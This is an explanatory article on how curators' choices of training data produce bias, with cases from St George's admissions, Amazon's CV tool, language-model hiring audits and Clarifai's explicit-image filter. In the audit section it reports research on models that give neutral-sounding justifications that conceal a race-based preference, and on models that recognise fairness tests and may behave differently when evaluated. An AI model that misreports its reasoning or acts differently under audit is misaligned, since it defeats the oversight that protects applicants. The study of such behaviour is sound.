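# Training-data bias in machine learning and the people who choose the data

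## What training-data bias is and how the choice of examples produces it

In machine learning, a program derives a rule, called the model, from examples instead of following a rule that a programmer wrote. These training examples might be photographs, CVs, web pages or a welfare office's old case files. Many have a label, such as "smiling", "hired" or "fraud", which is the answer the system learns to reproduce. Training-data bias is a skew in the examples or their labels that makes the model work worse for some groups of people, or treat them worse, even if nobody wrote a rule such as "reject women" into the code.

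However, somebody did decide which photographs to download, whose CVs to keep and who would judge which cases were fraud. Those decisions matter so much because of what a program does with the examples.

### How a model learns from labelled examples

A model meant to tell whether the person in a photograph is smiling starts as a formula with many adjustable numbers, set more or less at random, so its first answers are worthless. During training, a program runs some labelled photographs through the formula, compares the answers with the labels, calculates a penalty for the mismatch and nudges the numbers in the direction that makes the penalty smaller. It repeats this with more photographs until the answers mostly agree with the labels.

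The quantity that shrinks is the average penalty over all the examples. Write f for the model, x for an example, y for its label, J for the penalty and n for the number of examples. Training looks for the f that makes this as small as possible:

(1/n) × [J(f(x₁), y₁) + J(f(x₂), y₂) + … + J(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

That expression counts each example once, no matter who is in the photograph, and takes the label as the right answer even when it is wrong.

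The language model inside a chatbot goes through the same loop on text, where the next word of a passage serves as the label. (Human judgment comes back in later, when companies pay people to rate the model's answers.)

### Why a small group loses out

Suppose there are two groups of people, A and B, and training can produce one of two rules. In this invented example, Rule 1 is wrong for 2% of group A and 30% of group B, while Rule 2 is wrong for 5% of each group. Training produces whichever rule has the lower average error across the training examples, which depends on the share of examples that come from group B.

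If 500 of 10,000 examples (5%) come from B, rule 1 makes 190 mistakes on A and 150 on B, for a total of 340 and an average error of 3.4%. Rule 2 makes 475 mistakes on A and 25 on B, for a total of 500 and an average error of 5%. Training therefore selects rule 1, which gives the wrong answer for 30% of group B. If half the examples come from B instead, rule 1 makes 1,600 mistakes (16%) and rule 2 still makes 500, so the same learning procedure selects rule 2.

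If p is group B's share of the examples, rule 1 has an average error of 2% + 28% × p, while rule 2 stays at 5%. The two averages are equal when p is 3/28, or about 10.7%.

| Group B's share of the examples | Average error of rule 1 | Average error of rule 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4% | 5% |
| 10.7% | 5% | 5% |
| 50% | 16% | 5% |

A perfectly representative sample can still produce rule 1. If B makes up 5% of the country, it makes up 5% of the sample, and B loses. In *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning*, the MIT computer scientists Suresh and Guttag (2019) also warn that sampling from the true population is still likely to yield a less robust model for a minority of 5%. Their reason is slightly different. The model has few examples from that group to learn from, so its answers there are less certain, and a small group can have both problems at once.

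The remedy in the invented case is to collect more examples from B, or to count each existing one about 2.3 times, which raises B's effective share to the switching point. (Making some examples count more than others is called reweighting.) But group A's error then rises from 2% to 5%, and in a country where B is 5% of the population, the total number of mistakes goes up. Someone has to decide whether the improvement for B justifies this, and the average error alone is not enough to decide it. The example is also built so that no available rule does well on both groups, though a more flexible model with enough data might find one.

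Ordinary testing can easily miss the problem. Developers usually test a model on part of the collection that they held back from training. That part also has only 5% of its examples from group B, so the model is right on 96.6% of the test overall.

### When more examples don't help

Suresh and Guttag tell a story about two engineers. One sees that her smile detector misses more smiles on women's faces than on men's. She collects more pictures of women until she has as many of women as of men, and the detector improves. Her colleague has a set of job candidates with ratings that people gave them, and his model rarely predicts that a woman is suitable. He copies her fix by adding data on many more women, but his model behaves the same way.

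The smile detector had sampling bias, which means that the mix of examples in the data differs from the mix of people the system will be used on. The hiring model had label bias, a systematic error in the labels that differs between groups. When the engineer added more women to the hiring data, the same sort of rater had rated them, so the new labels had the same bias.

Suresh and Guttag note that when careless raters make random labelling errors, a model trained on enough data turns out about the same as if the labels had been correct. But errors that lean one way for women and another for men do not cancel out, however much data there is.

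### What "bias" means

The word "bias" causes confusion because statisticians use it more narrowly than most people do. *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a report from the US standards agency NIST, defines statistical bias as a systematic distortion, as opposed to a random error that evens out on average. A bathroom scale that always reads two kilos heavy is biased in this sense, even though it isn't unfair to any particular person or group.

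*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) locates social bias, which it calls "historical bias", wherever something relevant to the task depends on a sensitive characteristic, such as gender, "but in principle it should not". Measurement can't settle whether it should, because that is a value judgment. Suresh and Guttag report that women were 5% of Fortune 500 chief executives in 2018. An image search for "CEO" that showed women in 5% of its results would match that figure, but it would also reinforce the idea that bosses are men. Google changed its results to show more women. Whether that corrected the results or distorted them depends on what one thinks image search is for.

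Three kinds of social bias come up most often in this field. Ethnic bias disadvantages people of a particular ethnic origin. For example, a blink warning on Nikon cameras tended to treat Asian people as always blinking. Gender bias disadvantages people of a particular gender. Google Translate, for example, often wrote "he said" when translating Spanish news stories about women into English. Cultural bias treats one culture's habits as the norm. A website that blocks rare names as fakes will lock out people from places where parents like to give a child a unique name.

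*Design AI so that it's fair*, a 2018 comment in *Nature* by James Zou and Londa Schiebinger of Stanford University, gives the camera and the translator as examples. The translation software defaulted to "he" because masculine pronouns outnumbered feminine ones by about two to one in English text. Each "he said" that it put on the web added slightly to the imbalance in the text that the next system would learn from.

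### Discrimination, direct and indirect

Bias is a property of data or of a model, whereas discrimination happens to people, usually once a deployer (the organisation that uses the system on them) acts on the model's output. European law distinguishes direct from indirect discrimination, and *Non-discrimination law in Europe* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, Baranowska and colleagues, 2024) explains the distinction for non-lawyers. Direct discrimination means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as ethnicity, as when a company announces it won't hire people of a certain origin. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule that looks neutral but puts one group at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule serves a legitimate aim by appropriate and necessary means.

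Indirect discrimination does not require intent. An organisation is responsible even if it can prove it did not know its AI system was disadvantaging an ethnic group. This matters in machine learning because few people mean to discriminate, and the harm usually comes from a proxy, a recorded feature such as language skill or postcode that stands in for an unrecorded one such as ethnicity. Deleting the ethnicity column therefore achieves less than it seems to, because the model can learn much the same information from the remaining columns.

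A Dutch case from 2014 shows that a proven disparity by ethnicity is not necessarily unlawful discrimination, though the case did not involve AI. The life insurer Dazure charged more in poorer postcodes because people with low incomes die younger on average. In the Netherlands, low income is also correlated with an immigrant background. The country's non-discrimination authority found no direct discrimination, since Dazure had never asked about ethnicity, but it did find that a seemingly neutral practice led, on average, to higher prices for non-white customers. After consulting two academics about the justification, the authority accepted that income predicts life expectancy well, found no equally practical alternative, and concluded that the pricing was lawful.

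American law has a similar pair of ideas, disparate treatment and disparate impact, and the federal government has been abandoning disparate impact. ABC News's *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026) traces this change to an April 2025 executive order that told agencies to stop relying on disparate impact. In June 2026 the Justice Department declared the disparate-impact part of the guidelines of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency for job discrimination, unconstitutional. The EEOC is close to withdrawing its decades-old guidelines for employers and has sent the proposal to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. None of these actions is a court ruling. Private litigants can still bring disparate-impact claims under federal law, as the law firm Ogletree points out, and many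 states recognise them too.

### The people who choose, and what they choose

A curator is anyone who decides which examples, sources, labels or filters are used to create the training data, whatever their job title. An engineer who downloads a ready-made dataset because it is free is a curator, and so is a manager who tells a team to use ten years of hiring records. Annotators, who are paid to label examples or rate a model's answers, are curators when their answers become the labels. The recruiters who made the decisions in those hiring records are not curators, because they were filling jobs rather than choosing training data.

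Zou and Schiebinger complained in 2018 that computer scientists earned credit for ever cleverer algorithms, while few considered how the data had been collected. Researchers typically scraped websites using search terms they chose themselves, then had graduate students or online pieceworkers label the data. Zou and Schiebinger argued that such methods can unintentionally encode gender, ethnic and cultural bias. Their article is a commentary with no new experiment on this point, but later reviewers of the field found much the same habits. Paullada, Raji and colleagues (2021), in *Data and its (dis)contents*, quote one data scientist's policy: "if it is available to us, we ingest it."

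Bias can enter through at least six of a curator's choices. One is whose past decisions the model will copy, which is the choice the hiring engineer got wrong. If the raters marked women down, the training process scores the model as correct when it does the same.

Bias can also come from where each class of example is collected. If the "yes" examples come from one source and the "no" examples from another, a model can score well just by telling the sources apart. Paullada and colleagues describe models that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays using hospital-specific marks that happened to be in the images. When the sources show different groups of people, the model can end up sorting people by group.

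Most people think first of the choice of whom to include. Data from a smartphone app will underrepresent poorer and older people, who are less likely to own a smartphone. ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, drew about 45% of its pictures from the United States. Zou and Schiebinger describe a skin-cancer detector trained on 129,450 images, fewer than 5% of which showed dark-skinned people. Its makers did not test it on dark-skinned people, so nobody knew how well it worked for them.

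People then have to label the examples and decide what to do when labellers disagree, which is why Paullada and colleagues avoid the usual phrase "ground truth". When other researchers rebuilt ImageNet by following its original procedure, changing how many labellers had to agree on a label produced vastly different datasets.

Curators also remove data, often with a filter, which is a rule or model that automatically discards some items before training. Filters can inherit bias too. Paullada and colleagues discuss a dataset for detecting abusive comments in which comments containing words for queer identities were labeled "toxic" far too often. A filter trained on it would presumably discard much harmless writing by and about queer people.

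The last choice is what the model should predict. Developers use arrests because nobody has a complete record of who commits crimes, and they use painkiller prescriptions because nobody can measure a patient's pain directly. These labels are proxies, and they reflect the habits of whoever produced them. Where police patrol minority neighbourhoods more heavily, the same amount of crime yields more arrests, so a model that predicts arrests perfectly will still overstate the crime there.

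Bias can come from how a model is built and used as well as from its data. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) summarises a later version of Suresh and Guttag's scheme, which lists seven sources of harm, three in making the data and four in building and using the model. Researchers disagree about how much of the harm comes from each side. The EU's AI Act nonetheless regulates the data directly. Its Article 10, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, requires developers of high-risk systems to manage the origin, labelling and cleaning of their data and their assumptions about what the data measure, and to examine the data for bias. For the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, the duty starts on 2 December 2027, after a postponement described in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, an explainer from the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

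### Checking for bias

The usual check is an audit, which tests a system or dataset by comparing results between groups. Audits often compare the false positive rate, which is the share of people the system flags among those it should not flag. For example, suppose a fraud model assesses 1,000 honest benefit claimants from each of two groups (these numbers are also invented). If it flags 50 people in one group and 200 in the other, the false positive rates are 5% and 20%. The rate measures how often the system flags innocent people, but not how well it catches fraud, because the calculation leaves out people who committed it.

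People can disagree about which error matters more. Suresh and Guttag observe that with a policing model, the police may care most about not missing dangerous people, while residents of the neighbourhood may care most about not being wrongly marked as dangerous. Equalising one measure between groups can also widen the gap between them on another.

An auditor who wants to compare error rates by ethnicity has to know people's ethnicity, but the EU's data protection rules restrict the use of this sort of information, and getting explicit consent from everyone in a dataset is often infeasible. Zuiderveen Borgesius and colleagues wrote in 2024 that the AI Act makes an exception for finding and correcting bias, but only in high-risk systems, a limit they called short-sighted.

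## Selecting people by past decisions at St George's and Amazon

An organisation that wants a computer to choose among applicants can usually draw on examples from earlier years' applications, often with a record of who was accepted. In the 1970s, St George's Hospital Medical School in London began building an admissions program from its own selectors' decisions. Starting in 2014, Amazon tried something similar with CVs. Both systems marked women down, and St George's system also marked down people whose names did not sound European.

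### The admissions program at St George's

St George's had about 2,500 applicants a year, and its assessors rejected three-quarters of them on the written form alone, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Untold History of AI*. About 70% of interviewees received an offer, so most of the selection happened before the interviews. Reading the forms took a lot of time, and Geoffrey Franglen, the vice-dean and one of the assessors, thought a program could do it. He also hoped the program would be more consistent than his colleagues, because it would put every applicant through the same calculation.

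Franglen studied how he and the other assessors made their choices, then wrote a program that turned the details on each form into a score. According to *A Blot on the Profession* (1988), an editorial by Lowry and Macpherson in the *British Medical Journal*, he kept modifying the program until its scores matched the panel's gradings. In 1979 the school ran the program alongside the human assessors, and the two agreed 90 to 95% of the time. By 1982 the program was doing all the initial screening.

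Franglen did much the same job as a training program. The panel's gradings served as the labels, and he changed the rules until the mismatch was small. This was not machine learning as people now use the term, because he made the adjustments himself.

The panel at St George's had been giving women and applicants from ethnic minorities worse grades than their academic records could explain. A program that used only academic records would have scored those applicants better than the panel did, and each of them would have counted as an error. Penalizing applicants for being female or having a foreign name removed those errors, so the program came to give weight to sex and names. The application form did not ask about race, so the program used surname and place of birth to class each applicant as "Caucasian" or "non-Caucasian". The penalty could be 15 points for a non-European name and averaged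 three points for being female.

Some staff at the school knew about these rules years before the public did. They were worried about the lack of diversity among successful applicants, so they reviewed the program and noticed that it used names and birthplaces. Franglen told them that the rules came from data on earlier admissions and would make only a marginal difference. He was right about where the rules came from, but that was why they reproduced the bias in earlier admissions decisions.

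Joe Collier, then a senior lecturer at the school, describes what happened next in a blog post, *A Racist Episode*. In 1984 a junior administrator named William Evans complained internally that the program discriminated. His line manager told him to keep the matter confidential, "lest Dr Collier should hear of it". Collier had worked on discrimination for years and was already curious about a handwritten number he had seen on applicants' forms at interviews. He wrote four letters to the dean asking how the school selected its students, and got one reply, which did not answer the question.

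In November 1986 Collier happened to walk past an office where Evans was entering applications. He asked Evans to record one applicant as male and Caucasian, and the program gave a score of 19. When Evans changed the same applicant to female and non-Caucasian, the score rose to 37. Low scores were good, so the first version would get an interview and the second a rejection. The 18-point difference is the sum of the two penalties, 15 and three. Franglen came in during the test, and when Collier told him that the program was illegal, he replied, "It used to be worse."

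Collier had in effect run an audit with a sample of one. Researchers still test hiring software the same way, by changing only the name or sex on an application.

He took the discovery to Aggrey Burke, a psychiatrist at the school. *Remembering Dr Aggrey Burke FRCPsych*, from City St George's, describes a paper the two had published earlier that year on racial and sexual discrimination in student selection at London's medical schools. In December 1986, according to the editorial, they reported their employer to the Commission for Racial Equality, the public body that enforced Britain's race relations law.

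The commission published its findings on 25 February 1988. The school had practised both racial and sexual discrimination, and it accepted that the allegations were proven, as a minister told Parliament four days later (Hansard, 1988). Out of about 2,000 applicants a year, as many as 60 may have lost an interview purely because of their sex or racial origin. Younge (1995), in *Figure it out* for *Times Higher Education*, also gives 60 as the upper limit for one year, but refers only to non-Caucasian candidates.

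The consequences for the school were light. The commission decided not to serve a formal non-discrimination notice. St George's scrapped the program, tried to contact people who might have suffered, and offered places to three applicants it had rejected. It said that it had not known about the racial element and that nobody had raised the point when the program came up for review. That is hard to reconcile with what Evans and the internal reviewers had found. The commission criticized the school because many staff did not know what the program contained, and those who did know failed to report the bias.

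### Why agreement with the panel was no proof of fairness

According to the *British Medical Journal*'s editorial, Franglen's program added no bias of its own and only reproduced the selectors' existing bias. That is a fair account of where the bias came from. It is also why the 90 to 95% figure should not have reassured anybody. The figure measured how well the program copied the panel, so even a perfect score would have meant that the program was as biased as the panel.

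The figure could reveal little about bias, because a fair program could have passed the school's test with a similar score. Suppose the panel's bias denied interviews to 60 of 2,000 applicants and gave them to 60 others. A selector who shared all the panel's opinions except the bias would have decided those 120 cases differently and the other 1,880 identically, agreeing with the panel 94% of the time. In this example, a program could exceed 94% only by starting to copy the bias, so anyone who kept adjusting it to raise the score would be making it more biased.

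The program made the discrimination more consistent. Before 1982, an applicant with a foreign name might have been lucky enough to get an assessor who didn't mind, but the program gave every such applicant the same penalty. However, it also put the penalty in writing. IEEE Spectrum points out that discrimination was common at British universities at the time, and that the commission caught St George's because it could read the evidence in the code.

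### Why a diverse intake did not settle it either

St George's looked better than other medical schools. About 12% of its students had non-European names, compared with 5% at Westminster Medical School. Lowry and Macpherson found this "more worrying than reassuring", because it made them wonder what the other schools were doing.

The 12% meant little without the share of applicants who had such names, and nobody knew that share, since the form did not ask. National figures from a few years later show how much the comparison matters. In 1994, Younge reports, Black and Asian people made up about 5% of the British population and more than 9% of the home applicants whom universities accepted, so they seemed to be doing very well. But they also made up more than 11% of the people who applied. (Differences in grades or in choice of course might explain some of that gap.)

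Many of the minority students at St George's got in through clearing, the late-summer round in which British universities fill leftover places with applicants who already have their exam results. Clearing accounted for 37% of non-Caucasian entrants, against 11% of Caucasian ones. Selectors there or elsewhere had passed over these applicants, who then got the grades and took places that were still empty. The student body therefore looked diverse without any change in how the program treated applicants at the initial screening.

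The commission recommended asking about racial origin on the application form, to make it possible to compare applicants with entrants. In *Medical school applicants from ethnic minority groups*, McManus, Richards and colleagues (1995) followed 6,901 people who applied to Britain's 28 medical schools in 1990. Having a European surname predicted acceptance better than ethnic origin did, as one would expect if selectors were still reacting to the name on the form.

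### Amazon's CV-scoring tool

Nobody at Amazon wrote a penalty for women into its recruiting tool, unlike at St George's, where somebody could have found the penalty by opening the program. The public account of Amazon's tool comes from *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), a Reuters report based on five anonymous sources familiar with the project.

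Amazon set up the team in Edinburgh, where it grew to about a dozen people. They wanted a tool that would rate candidates from one to five stars, so that a recruiter could put in 100 CVs and get back the best five. They built 500 models, each for a particular job function and location, that recognised some 50,000 terms from past candidates' CVs. They trained the models on CVs the company had received over ten years, most of them from men.

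By 2015 Amazon realised that the tool was not rating candidates for software jobs and other technical posts in a gender-neutral way. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and graduates of two women's colleges. It gave little weight to common skills, such as knowing a programming language, because nearly every applicant listed them. It favoured verbs that appeared more often on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and "captured".

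Dastin does not report how the models were trained to identify a good candidate. Later papers often say the models learned from who got hired, which may be right, but the type of bias depends on it. If the labels were hiring decisions, a shortage of women would not by itself make the word "women's" lower an applicant's score. The women who used the word would also need to have been hired at a lower rate than other applicants, and if recruiters' prejudice caused that, it was label bias. If the models instead gave high scores to CVs that resembled the old ones, the word's rarity in those CVs would have been enough to lower the score, which is closer to sampling bias. Either way, the curator chose to treat ten years of applications to a mostly male industry as the standard for future ones.

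Amazon edited the models to make them neutral to the terms it had found. Dastin's sources said the models might still find other ways of sorting candidates that could prove discriminatory. By early 2017 the company had disbanded the team. Besides the sexism that people usually remember, the sources gave a second reason for scrapping the tool. They said that because of problems with the data, it often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random.

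It's also unclear how many women the tool harmed, if any, and there is no estimate like the commission's figure of 60 applicants a year at St George's. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool "to evaluate candidates". The company did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the tool's recommendations, but the sources said recruiters never relied on those alone.

### Why deleting gender leaves it in the data

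Amazon's repair failed to convince its own staff because a CV contains far more clues to gender than anyone could list. In *Degendering Resumes for Fair Algorithmic Resume Screening*, Parasurama and Sedoc (2021) studied these clues using about 709,000 CVs from applicants to eight American IT firms who had reported their gender. Men and women often do different jobs, which would make guessing too easy, so they paired each man's CV with one from a woman with similar skills and experience and the same level and field of degree. This left 174,000 CVs from each gender. They then trained models to predict gender while removing more and more of the text.

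The score below is the chance that the model ranks one man's CV and one woman's CV in the correct order. Random guessing scores 0.50 and a perfect model scores 1.00.

| What Parasurama and Sedoc removed | Type of model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Simple word-based model | 0.85 |
| Names, email addresses and web links | Simple word-based model | 0.78 |
| Also words such as "waitress" and "salesman" | Simple word-based model | 0.75 |
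| Also hobbies | Simple word-based model | 0.75 |
| The same items | Language model | 0.82 |
| Also the 1,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.78 |
| Also the 10,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.72 |
| Also the 40,000 most revealing features | Language model | 0.54 |

Most employers who anonymise CVs would stop at the deletions in the third or fourth row. A better model then recovers much of the information they removed, since it can use style and context as well as single words. Some of the remaining clues were ordinary verbs. Women's CVs were more likely to contain "volunteered" and "organized", and men's "competed" and "founded". The low scores at the bottom of the table probably make the deletions look more effective than they were. Parasurama and Sedoc did not retrain the model after each round of deletions, and a retrained model might have found clues that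 the original did not use.

The researchers also trained a model to predict which applicants had received a callback. Its predictions got worse once they had removed enough words to bring the gender score below about 0.70. Some words that reveal gender also contain information about the job.

A model that could infer gender does not necessarily use it. Parasurama and Sedoc point out that a biased result requires both labels that favour one gender and a model able to tell the genders apart. When both are present, the word "volunteered" helps the model match the old decisions, and training gives it a lower weight without anything in the system representing "woman". Removing the word "women's" does not change the old decisions, so the model will learn to use the next best clue.

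Language models can add traces of gender to a CV that remain after the name is removed. Leininger, Veit and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?*, combined each of 30 anonymous profiles from a German job-matching company with the same 40 names and had several language models write CVs from them, 1,200 per model. Each profile's facts were the same for every name. The researchers then deleted the names and personal details and neutralised gendered job titles, for example by changing *Beraterin*, a female consultant, to *Berater*. A simple classifier could still reliably identify which CVs had been written for a man's name, because the models had used slightly different neutral words with the same meaning for men and women. Whether the name was Turkish or German left a much weaker trace.

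### How language models treat CVs now

Many companies no longer need to train a model on their own files, because a general-purpose language model can rate a CV without them. A class action over Workday's screening software is going ahead in California. Researchers, meanwhile, test language models for discrimination with a method that economists use on human employers. The economists send out fictitious applications that are identical except for the name. In the largest recent American experiment, with about 83,000 applications, distinctively Black names lowered the rate at which employers contacted applicants by 2.1 percentage points.

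In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three models that convert texts into lists of numbers, with similar lists for texts with similar content. They put different first names on 554 CVs, all with the surname Williams, compared the CVs with 571 job descriptions, and treated the closest 10% as selected. In tests across nine occupations, the models significantly favoured White names in 85.1% of cases and Black names in 8.6%. They favoured men's names in 51.9% and women's in 11.1%. They favoured White men over Black men in every comparison between the two.

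A further test in the same paper complicates the racial result. To reflect the American population, Wilson and Caliskan had picked White names that were about 5.5 times as common in a large body of text as the Black names. When they repeated the test with names that were equally common, the models favoured Black names in 51.9% of cases and White names in 22.2%. Part of the original gap may therefore have come from how common the names were rather than from race as such. Applicants with unusual names would still be at a disadvantage, and White names are more common in real applicant pools.

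Later studies have mostly found gaps in the other direction. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) asked 14 models to act as a hiring manager and answer yes or no to applicants for real American job postings, using 24,024 pairs of CVs that differed only in whether the name was Black or White. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes to White names 2.12 percentage points more often, about the same as the gap among human employers. Of the 13 models released since 2024, nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear gap. Two of the nine results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests. On gender, GPT-3.5 favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the 12 newer models with results favoured women, by up to 5.8 points.

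These gaps are small. Even GPT-3.5 gave both CVs in a pair the same answer in about 94% of cases. But a screening tool may process hundreds of thousands of applications, so a consistent two-point gap affects many people. As Gao and colleagues say, favouring women or Black applicants over others with the same qualifications is also unequal treatment.

### Why the studies disagree

Developers give a model extra training after it has learned from ordinary text. Gao and colleagues suspect that this training first pushed models away from the pro-White patterns in the text, then pushed them too far, and has lately brought them closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit that account, with a pro-White gap in 2023, a pro-Black one in 2024 and none in 2026. The explanation is reasonable but still needs an experiment, because the evidence for the earlier pro-White gap comes from a single model, GPT-3.5,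 and the study didn't compare any model before and after the extra training.

The age of the models can't be the whole explanation, because the result also depends on what researchers ask for. In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of 2,484 CVs, for two genders and six ethnic groups, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions a higher average estimate, by 0.98 to 2.82%. One of the five was a DeepSeek model, and in the study by Gao and colleagues a DeepSeek model had favoured women by 2.12 points when asked whether to call the applicant back. A system could quite possibly favour women for callbacks and then suggest paying them less.

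The studies also signal gender in different ways. Keita and colleagues changed the name, title and pronouns, and also some of the descriptions, so that the man might be "decisive" and the woman "empathetic". To separate the effects, they swapped the descriptions in 300 of the CVs, giving men the "female" ones and women the "male" ones. The "male" descriptions raised the salary in every combination they tested. The name, title and pronouns had a detectable effect in only half of the combinations, where they accounted for roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap. Changing only the name would have produced a smaller difference, and sometimes none.

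Adding context can expose a gap that a simpler test misses. Earlier researchers had found that an instruction not to discriminate was enough to remove the bias. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) kept such instructions but added realistic details such as the company's name, a description of its culture and an order to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12%, with every gap favouring Black over White applicants or women over men. Even without names, membership of an alumni network at a historically Black college could be enough to produce a gap. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral-sounding justifications that didn't mention race.

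The models may also behave differently because they can tell they are being tested. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, gave five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, applications for jobs, loans and urgent medical care under different names. When one request contained the same application under four names, the models ranked all four equally every time. When asked afterwards what that kind of request was for, they called it a test of fairness or bias 89% of the time. However, they also gave equal rankings to applications that differed only in a hobby, so the equal rankings do not prove that the models were hiding a preference.

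Vohra and Ravikiran therefore ran a disguised version, in which the applications differed in quality as well as in name. Across 40,726 requests, none of their 36 planned comparisons between ethnic groups showed a gap that remained statistically significant after correction. For simple yes-or-no decisions on job applicants, their margin of error allows for a gap of about half a point, so these models probably do not have a bias as large as GPT-3.5's. But the hiring tests used only 12 underlying CVs, and the prompts were minimal, without the company details that had a large effect in Karvonen and Marks's tests.

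The order of the list did make a difference. The applicant listed first gained about a tenth of a place in a ranking of four, at least as much as any ethnic group gained or lost. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) similarly reports no overall difference in scores by name, but a significant effect of position when a model compares several CVs at once. It also gives examples of differences for particular pairings of model and job, which an average over all jobs would hide.

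In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) analysed nearly a million summaries that four models wrote of CVs with different names on them. The facts in the summaries stayed largely the same, but the praise and criticism shifted with the name, mostly in the most extreme summaries. When a second model made hiring decisions from these summaries, some applicants won a job because of their name and others lost one, so an audit that compared only average results would find nothing wrong.

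### No single set of hiring records

Investigators at St George's could trace the penalty to a panel of assessors, and engineers at Amazon could go back to ten years of CVs. Dutch cities that trained welfare-fraud models on their own past investigations could likewise go back to those records. A general-purpose language model has no comparable set of records. Its developer trained it first on an enormous mixture of text, in which hiring is one subject among millions, and then on further examples and people's ratings of its answers. The employer then adds instructions. A preference for one name over another could come from any of these sources, or from several at once, and the people who selected the text may never have thought about recruitment.

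Wilson and Caliskan also found that women's names sometimes came out ahead for jobs including engineering, where women were 15.4% of the workforce. This counts against the idea that the models simply copied the make-up of each occupation, because they should then have favoured women's names most where women are most common. Wilson and Caliskan suggest that the models learned general associations in which White and male are the default, though this fits poorly with the reversal they found when they matched the names for frequency.

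Wilson and Caliskan could not check the explanation against the training data. All three models were built on Mistral-7B, whose developer has kept its training text secret, so they had to estimate how common each name was from a public collection of text instead.

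## Clarifai's filter for explicit images

Clarifai, a start-up in New York, trained its pornography filter on explicit images from pornography sites and safe ones from stock-photo services. Hardly anyone would dispute labelling the images this way. But dark-skinned people appeared more often in the pornography than in the stock photos, and the filter learned to treat dark skin as a sign of pornography.

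### What Deborah Raji found

Deborah Raji, an engineering student at the University of Toronto, interned at Clarifai in 2017. She helped build a model that clients would use to flag nudity and pornography as "not safe for work" (NSFW). According to MIT Technology Review's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji* (2020), the model flagged photos of people of colour at a much higher rate than photos of white people. Raji traced this to the training data, in which the stock photos showed mostly white people and the pornography showed a much more diverse group.

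Raji told the company about the problem, but it kept using the model. She remembers colleagues objecting that it was hard enough to get any data at all, and asking, "How can we think about diversity in data?" Metz (2021), in *Who Is Making Sure the A.I. Machines Aren't Racist?*, attributes the problem to the people choosing the data, who were mostly white men and did not realise it was biased. That may explain why they picked those sources, but by Raji's account, they kept the model after she pointed out the problem because they thought better data was too much trouble.

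This account comes largely from Raji. Clarifai did not respond to a request for comment for TIME's *Inioluwa Deborah Raji*, and the statement its chief executive gave Metz was about facial recognition. The published accounts give no error rates, so the size of the gap is unclear. Raji, who left in 2018 to audit commercial face-analysis systems, told Silicon Republic that the problem was "a very industry-wide thing". At least one public collection, *Adult content dataset*, was built the same way. Its explicit images came from pornography sites, with "actors of many ethnicities", and its safe images came from general-purpose image platforms.

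### Red lips and navels

Clarifai had publicly described a very similar fault a year before Raji's discovery. Its *What convolutional neural networks look at when they look at nudity* (2016) examines an early version of the company's NSFW filter with a technique that shows how to change a picture to raise the model's explicitness score. For one photo of a woman, the change was redder lips. The filter had learned that red lips and navels were signs of explicit content, probably because too few of the safe training images contained them.

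The company's ordinary tests would never have revealed this, because the 428,271 test images had the same shortage of harmless red lips and navels as the training data. Clarifai kept changing the training data until the model learned better signs of explicit content. Raji found the same kind of error, with dark skin in place of red lips. The similarity makes her account easier to believe, and it means that somebody at the company already knew what to do about the error she found.

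### How two sources turn skin tone into a clue

An example with invented numbers shows how this happens. Suppose the training data consists of 1,000 explicit and 1,000 safe images, each showing one person. Dark-skinned people appear in 30% of the explicit images and 5% of the safe ones.

| Person in the image | Explicit images | Safe images | Chance of "explicit" from skin tone alone |
|---|---|---|---|
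| Dark-skinned | 300 | 50 | 86% |
| Light-skinned | 700 | 950 | 42% |

Of the 350 images of dark-skinned people, 300 (86%) are explicit, compared with 700 of the 1,650 images of light-skinned people. Labelling every dark-skinned person "explicit" and every light-skinned person "safe" would be correct for 62.5% of the images, compared with 50% for tossing a coin, which is enough of an advantage for training to make the filter rely on skin colour.

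A real filter uses the whole picture, and skin tone matters most when the rest of the picture is ambiguous. Suppose a beach photo's other features suggest a 20% chance that it is explicit, or odds of 1 to 4, and that skin tone is independent of those features within each class. Dark skin is six times as common in the explicit images as in the safe ones, so it raises the odds to 6 to 4, a 60% chance. Light skin is less common in the explicit images (70%, against 95% of the safe ones), so it lowers the chance to 16%. A filter that flags everything above 50% would block the photo if the swimmer had dark skin and let it through if the swimmer had light skin. A photo of someone in a winter coat might start from a chance of 0.1%, and would pass whatever the person's skin tone.

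### Why more images from the same sources would not help

A collection 100 times as large from the same two sources would contain 30,000 explicit and 5,000 safe images of dark-skinned people, so an image of a dark-skinned person would still have an 86% chance of being explicit. The additional images would only give the model stronger statistical evidence for the same pattern.

The engineer with the smile detector fixed it by adding photos of women. But adding photos of dark-skinned people to Clarifai's data would help only if the photos went into the safe class, and adding more pornography with dark-skinned actors would make the filter worse. Counting who appears in the dataset as a whole would not reveal the problem. In the invented example, dark-skinned people appear in 17.5% of all the images, which might seem acceptable.

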